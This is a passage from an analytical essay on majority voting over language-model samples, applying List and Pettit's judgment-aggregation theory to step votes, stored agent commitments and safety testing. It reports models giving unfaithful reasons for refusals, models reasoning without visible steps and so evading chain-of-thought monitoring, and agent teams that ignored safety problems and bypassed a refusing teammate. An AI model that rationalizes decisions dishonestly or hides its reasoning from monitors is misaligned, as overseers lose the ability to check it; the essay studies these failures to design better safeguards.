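Unfaithful reasoning can badly distort a step vote. Suppose a model refuses a claim in 90 percent of samples because the customer's letter is rude, but gives as its reason that one of the two conditions, chosen at random, is unmet. The other 10 percent of samples accept both conditions. Then 55 percent of the samples accept each condition, so the step vote approves the claim even though 90 percent of the samples refused it. With three conditions, two thirds of the samples would accept each one even if every sample refused the claim. The step vote would still approve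 it, although none of the refusals were based on the conditions.

Paying might be the right decision, but the votes on the steps are no evidence for it. They reflect how the model's rationalizations are distributed across the steps. The final-answer vote is no better in this example, since it reproduces the model's bias directly.

Mehta tried to measure whether voting makes reasoning more faithful. Four models answered 100 GSM8K problems with 1, 5 and 20 samples, and also answered each problem without written reasoning. A sample counted as faithful if its answer differed from the one given without reasoning, so a score of 0.54 means that 54 percent of samples differed.

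| Model | Accuracy with 1, 5 and 20 samples (%) | Faithfulness with 1, 5 and 20 samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78, 90, 86 | 0.540, 0.510, 0.499 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78, 74.3, 74.3 | 0.270, 0.891, 0.661 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98, 99, 98 | 0.440, 0.476, 0.541 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 81, 86, 83 | 0.260, 0.212, 0.217 |

The only statistically significant change in accuracy was GPT-5.2's improvement with five samples. Faithfulness rose significantly for Claude Opus 4.5 with both 5 and 20 samples, and for DeepSeek-v3.2 with 20. Mehta concludes that the effect of voting depends on the model, and suggests that Claude "overthinks" when it has to produce several lines of reasoning and second-guesses answers that were right at first.

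That explanation doesn't fit the procedure. Each sample came from the same prompt, which included none of the other samples, so the model had no earlier answers to second-guess. Faithfulness is also an average over individual samples, so drawing more of them should make the average more precise, not move it from 0.27 to 0.89 and back to 0.66.

A fault in collecting or reading the answers is more likely. When the program found no clearly marked answer, it took the last number in the response, and a misread answer usually counts as faithful because it differs from the answer given without reasoning. The accuracies are also suspicious. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78 percent with one sample, while Li and Long, using voting with the smaller and older gpt-4.1-mini, measured an error rate of only 3.9 percent on the same benchmark. An accuracy of 74.3 percent is also impossible on exactly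 100 problems. The study therefore gives little reason to think voting changes faithfulness in either direction.

The single-sample scores are more informative, though the same faults may affect them. Depending on the model, 46 to 74 percent of single samples gave the same answer as the model did without written reasoning, so in those cases it apparently didn't need to write out the steps. That doesn't make the steps false or invented, since a person who can add 48 and 24 mentally can still write down correct working. A high score doesn't prove that the reasoning is good either, because a sample can count as faithful and still contain logical errors, as Mehta acknowledges.

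Written steps have become less necessary. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that recent models more often solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the problems earlier models solved would take the student at most 6 minutes. The trend will probably continue, because OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining and some changes in model design improve this ability.

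### What a step vote can still count

A step can be useful evidence even if the model didn't use it to produce the answer. The claim that Natalia sold 24 clips in May is correct however the model arrived at 72. But in a step vote, each verdict should depend on the evidence about that step rather than on an answer the model has already chosen.

A developer can test this by editing a customer's letter from an old case so that the fault appears a month too late. The verdicts on the date should change, and the verdicts on the defect should stay the same. If both change, the model is probably fitting its findings to a decision. Mehta describes a related test by Lanham and colleagues, which inserts a mistake into the written reasoning and checks whether the final answer changes. If it stays the same, that suggests the written steps had little influence on it.

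A model that can answer without writing its reasoning may also produce samples that contain only "refuse", with no verdict on either condition to count. The developer could ask for the reasons afterward, but the refusal would already be in the model's context, and the model may just generate a justification for it. Asking for the verdicts first is better, although a capable model's decision may be fixed before it writes anything.

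Systems that use a separate call for each step, as MAKER does, are less exposed to this problem. Each call returns the answer to a small question, so the system can count it as a vote without assuming that any explanation is faithful. Later steps then build on the winning answer. For a warranty claim, one call could determine only when the fault appeared and another only what caused it, and a program could then apply the warranty terms. If neither prompt mentions the claim, the model has less opportunity to fit its findings to a preferred outcome, though it might still infer the purpose from the customer's letter.

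Separate calls can make a step harder by removing the rest of the problem, as Pushkin and Abbé found with GPT-5.2 on the larger checkers puzzles. They also prevent the model from keeping its answers consistent, because no call includes the answers from the others. This doesn't matter for the two warranty conditions, since any combination of verdicts on them is possible, but it does for questions that constrain one another. Three separate votes could again put Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw, and the system would need a whole-set rule to turn them into an order.

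## What the voting system as a whole is committed to

Even if every sample is consistent and its written steps are honest, the system can reach a verdict that no sample shares. In the same way, the three employees all opposed giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device, but their votes on the reasons for buying it favored doing so. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit 2003) extends the example from judgments to intentions. If the group votes on the reasons, the person chairing the meeting can announce that the group intends to give up the pay rise, although no employee intends this at that moment. The employees will go along with the decision afterward, so their intentions result from the group's intention and do not make it up.

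### An action that every sample refuses

The same could happen with an AI agent that acts on its own. Suppose one manages a company's computers and may move customer records to a new server if and only if the move is authorized, reversible and harmless. It draws three samples before acting.

| | Authorized? | Reversible? | Harmless? | May it act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
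| Sample 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Sample 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Every sample refuses, but the step vote approves the move.

Drawing more samples can make a step vote more likely to approve a move that every sample refuses. Suppose every sample refuses and gives exactly one of the three objections, chosen at random. A step vote then approves the move 22 percent of the time with three samples and 96 percent of the time with 41. A tester who ran the model a thousand times, one sample at a time, would see only refusals and might conclude that the system is safe. With ten conditions, each could have 90 percent support while every sample refuses.

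Knowing each sample's verdict on an action isn't enough to determine the system's verdict. One also needs to know the aggregation rule and the votes on the reasoning steps, and those votes depend on how the developer divided the question. A safety test should therefore run the whole system, including the vote.

The step vote's approval would be hard to defend here. If each condition has even odds of holding beforehand, and the verdicts are independent and correct 80 percent of the time, a one-vote lead on each of the three conditions gives only a 51 percent chance (0.8³) that all three hold. Requiring both the step vote and the final-answer vote to approve before the agent acts is the same as using the final-answer vote alone, because it is the stricter of the two when every condition must hold.

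### Judgments that pile up over time

A final-answer vote gives no verdict on the reasoning steps, so its result can't contradict one. This works for a single question, but Pettit argues that a group with a lasting purpose can't avoid the dilemma so easily. Such a group has to keep judging what it can do and which means would work, and these judgments go on record. Eventually, its past judgments will imply an answer to a new question that a majority may reject.

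If the group follows the majority, it contradicts itself. Its actions then can't all serve the same purpose, and members and outsiders lose confidence in it. Pettit accepts that groups sometimes give up an earlier judgment instead, but a group that always did this would never be bound by its decisions. He concludes that a lasting group must keep its judgments consistent, and that this will often mean overruling its members.

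This problem can arise even when members share no reasons. Each earlier decision may have won a majority whose members all had different grounds for it. The problem can also arise with samples that solve a problem by unrelated routes and have no common steps to vote on, because once a system stores their winning answers, those answers can serve as premises for later questions.

List and Pettit give the example of a political party that promises in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defense spending, each time after a majority vote. In September, it has to decide whether to cut other spending. Suppose everyone agrees that the party can't keep both promises without these spending cuts. The table adapts the votes that Pettit gives for a similar case.

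| | Cut taxes? | Raise defense spending? | Cut other spending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | yes | no | no |
| Member 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If the party follows the September majority, it will have made promises it can't all keep, and Pettit thinks it would become a laughing-stock. If it keeps its earlier promises, it cuts other spending against the wishes of two of its three members.

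### How the order of decisions fixes the outcome

The party cuts other spending only because that question came last. *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, 2002) studies groups that take questions one at a time and let earlier decisions bind later ones. If the earlier decisions imply an answer to the next question, the group adopts that answer. Otherwise, it follows the vote. The group's decisions stay consistent because no new decision can contradict the earlier ones.

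Applied to the party, this rule gives three different programs.

| Last question | Decided by vote | Forced by the record | Resulting program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other spending | Cut taxes, raise defense spending | Cut other spending | Member 1's |
| Defense spending | Cut taxes, don't cut other spending | Don't raise defense spending | Member 2's |
| Taxes | Raise defense spending, don't cut other spending | Don't cut taxes | Member 3's |

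Nobody's opinion changes from one row to the next. Whoever chooses the last question decides which member gets their whole program.

The order of voting can even override a unanimous view. In List's example, a government decides whether to spend more on education, health care and defense, and whether to raise taxes. Each spending increase has a two-to-one majority. Everyone opposes a tax rise but agrees that all three increases together would require one. If the government votes on taxes first, it rejects the rise and later has to drop one of the spending increases. If it votes on taxes last, after approving all three increases, it must accept a tax rise that every member opposes.

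List proves that the order of the questions can change whether a group accepts a proposition or its negation exactly when the verdicts it would give on each question separately include two internally consistent sets, one implying the proposition and the other its negation. In the party's case, the majorities for cutting taxes and raising defense spending imply a cut in other spending, while another majority rejects that cut. The theorem also applies to a single agent, so the order of the questions could also change the conclusions of a model that contradicts itself, without any voting.

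Developers can check for this problem by putting every question to the samples separately, using the same documents and nothing from the agent's memory, and then seeing whether the majority verdicts are consistent. If they are, and no vote is tied, the order of the questions can't change the outcome.

### An agent that reasons from its own conclusions

Suppose an agent handles the warranty claim over several days and stores the result of each vote. If it votes on the dates and then the defect, it records that both conditions hold and has to pay. If it votes on coverage first and then the dates, it records a refusal, then records that the fault appeared in time. Those two entries imply that there was no manufacturing defect, so it must record that too, even though two of the three samples found one. Someone who later counts defective machines from these records would get the wrong number.

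The agent may behave this way even without a formal rule. If its developer puts stored conclusions into each new prompt, the samples may accept them. If the prompt states that the fault appeared in time and was a manufacturing defect, all three samples might vote to pay. The log would then show a unanimous decision, although two of the samples would have voted to refuse if the prompt had contained only the customer's letters.

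Some evidence suggests that models adjust their answers to those of others. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), researchers repeatedly picked one agent at random, showed it the opinions of all the others and asked which opinion it supported. These groups sometimes moved away from their natural behavior. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), the words that agents preferred before interacting often differed from the words on which groups of 24 settled. Groups of Llama models almost always settled on the same word from a given pair, while groups of GPT models showed only mild effects. Ordinary samples can't influence one another like this, but a shared memory could let earlier votes influence later ones.

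List mentions legal precedent, political credibility and the cost of reversing a decision as reasons for a group to stick to its earlier conclusions. These reasons apply to a company that has told a customer that the repair is covered, but not to a note that an agent stored an hour ago and that nobody has relied on. The agent can reopen that question by drawing a few more samples, while a party can't take back a public promise that easily. Pettit's argument therefore gives an agent a good reason to keep its judgments consistent, but a weaker reason to favor the older ones.

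### What the system's verdict depends on

List and Pettit argue in *Group agency and supervenience* that a rational group's judgment on a proposition can't in general depend only on its members' judgments on that proposition. It has to depend on their judgments as a whole.

The three samples that each raise a different objection to moving the records all say that the agent may not act. So do three others that all consider the move authorized and reversible but harmful. The step vote approves the move in the first group and refuses it in the second, so its verdict on the action can't depend only on the samples' verdicts on the action. But two groups with the same complete table of votes and the same rule always get the same result. Philosophers say that the group's judgments *supervene* on those of its members, which means that the group's judgments can't differ unless something about the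 members differs too. For Pettit, this shows that a group can have judgments of its own without being anything mysterious.

The argument concerns groups that need judgments on several connected questions. A system that votes only on final answers can depend on those answers alone.

*How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) objects that List and Pettit's reasoning is invalid. They start from the fact that a group must often believe things that few members believe, and infer that facts about the group don't readily reduce to facts about individuals. But a group's belief could depend on its members' attitudes short of belief toward the same proposition. For example, a system might approve an action if every sample gives at least a 40 percent probability that it is allowed. It could then approve an action that every sample rates as probably forbidden, even without voting on the reasoning steps.

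This is a good objection to inferring too much from a surprising verdict, but it matters less for a step vote, because anyone can read the program and see that the verdict comes from the votes on the steps. The article also argues that it is either false or uncontroversial to say that one can't predict a group's attitudes from facts about its members. For a simple voting system, the claim is false, because anyone with the rule and the full table can work out the result, though someone who sees only the samples' final answers may get it wrong.

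### Whether the system is a further agent

One can accept all this and still deny that the system believes anything. The philosopher Anthony Quinton, whom Pettit discusses, held that attributing beliefs to a group is only a manner of speaking. On this view, saying that the working class is determined to resist a law just means that all or most workers are. Pettit replies that this can't describe employees who follow the votes on the premises, because the group approves a sacrifice that every member rejects.

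A critic could answer that the decision is just the output of a rule. Three guesses can average to a number that nobody guessed, but no one would attribute an opinion to the average. List himself points out that we can describe a group as having attitudes without assuming "group minds", since the attitude may be just the majority verdict.

Whether a voting system has beliefs is best judged by what happens to its output afterward. For Pettit, a system has beliefs if it acts on them, draws conclusions from them and revises them when it meets contrary evidence, at least under favorable conditions. An opinion poll may find majorities for lower taxes, more defense spending and more spending on everything else. We can criticize a party for inconsistency if it adopts all three as its program, but we can't reasonably criticize the public, because nobody expects it to make its majority opinions fit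 together. A single vote over samples resembles the poll, while an agent that stores the results of its votes, acts on them and corrects them is more like the party.

*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* proposes testing this idea on cases in which the US Supreme Court stated a premise that only a minority of the justices supported. If such premises carry as much weight in later cases as reasoning that a majority supported, this would suggest that the Court has a mind of its own. If the majority's reasoning carries more weight, the Court's views may be no more than those of its members.

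A developer could run a similar test on an agent with memory. The agent will have stored some conclusions because most samples supported them, and others because they followed from earlier entries, even though most samples rejected them. If later decisions rely on both kinds equally, the stored conclusions are guiding the agent regardless of majority support. It would then make sense to call them the system's commitments, whether or not they count as beliefs.

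In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List sets a higher standard for agency. An agent needs states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. List thinks some organized groups meet this standard, and describes them as AI systems that run on social instead of electronic hardware. His main argument is that we can't explain how firms and countries behave without treating them as agents, which is a provisional reason to think they are agents. That argument is weak for a program that counts votes, since the samples and the counting rule already explain what it does.

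In *Collective Wisdom*, List also describes a *proto-agent*, which has beliefs or judgments but, unlike a full agent, doesn't need desires. A well-organized expert panel may be one. A voting system with a memory fits this description better than that of a full agent.

List admits that he has no impossibility theorem showing that an AI system's agency can't be reduced to that of the people who design or operate it. He doesn't think he needs one, because those people only influence what the system judges, whereas a committee's judgments are made up of its members' judgments. A system that votes over samples is like a committee, because its judgments are made up of its samples' judgments. The List-Pettit theorem therefore applies to the relation between the system and its samples, but not to the relation between the system and its developers.

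### Judgments and goals

None of this shows that a voting system can have a goal that its samples lack. Pettit infers the group's intention from the employees' judgment by assuming that the group acts on its verdict. The purpose of the vote is already given, as it is for the agent that manages the company's computers. When that agent approves a move that every sample refuses, its judgment about whether the move is allowed differs from theirs, but it doesn't acquire a goal of moving records.

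Pettit (2023) argues in *Five elements of group agency* that a group has a goal only if something about the group determines how it would pursue that goal in different circumstances. Strangers who form a chain on a beach to save a drowning child act together, but nothing about them as a group determines what they would have done on a mountain, or with a life raft. A group agent such as a company or a church has procedures for pursuing its purposes as circumstances change.

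To show that a voting system had a goal of its own, researchers would have to vary its circumstances. They could block the transfer of records and see whether the system kept approving other ways to achieve the same end, including ways that every sample refused. They would also have to rule out the simpler explanation that the step vote approves many kinds of action because the samples' objections are often split among different steps. That would make the system lenient, which can be dangerous, but wouldn't show that it had a goal.

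The closest experiments involve teams of agents that divide up a task instead of voting. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared such teams with single agents on 12 business and software tasks. On average, the teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale for consulting proposals, and 2.27 points higher excluding refusals. When an agent within a team refused, the team's proposal was often unaffected because the other agents stopped emailing that agent and continued without it.

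A pattern across so many tasks is better evidence of a change in goals than one surprising vote, but later work points to another cause. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and only 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always have larger gaps, and Mythos Preview had the smallest one on another task. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program and more likely to ignore or explain away problems outside their own part. The teams seem to have neglected a goal that a single agent would have pursued,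 rather than adopted a new one.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that such studies define alignment in different ways, and that none shows the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The teams may have made existing flaws worse. In the invented customer records case, by contrast, every sample gives the cautious answer, and the voting rule alone produces the approval.

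The most reliable remedy Srinivasan and colleagues found was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, let it change any part, and give the team written safety requirements. A step vote has no comparable safeguard, because each vote covers one condition and verdicts on the whole action aren't counted. A developer could add a final check that judges the whole action and can veto it. In the customer records case, even one of the three samples would have been enough to stop the move.
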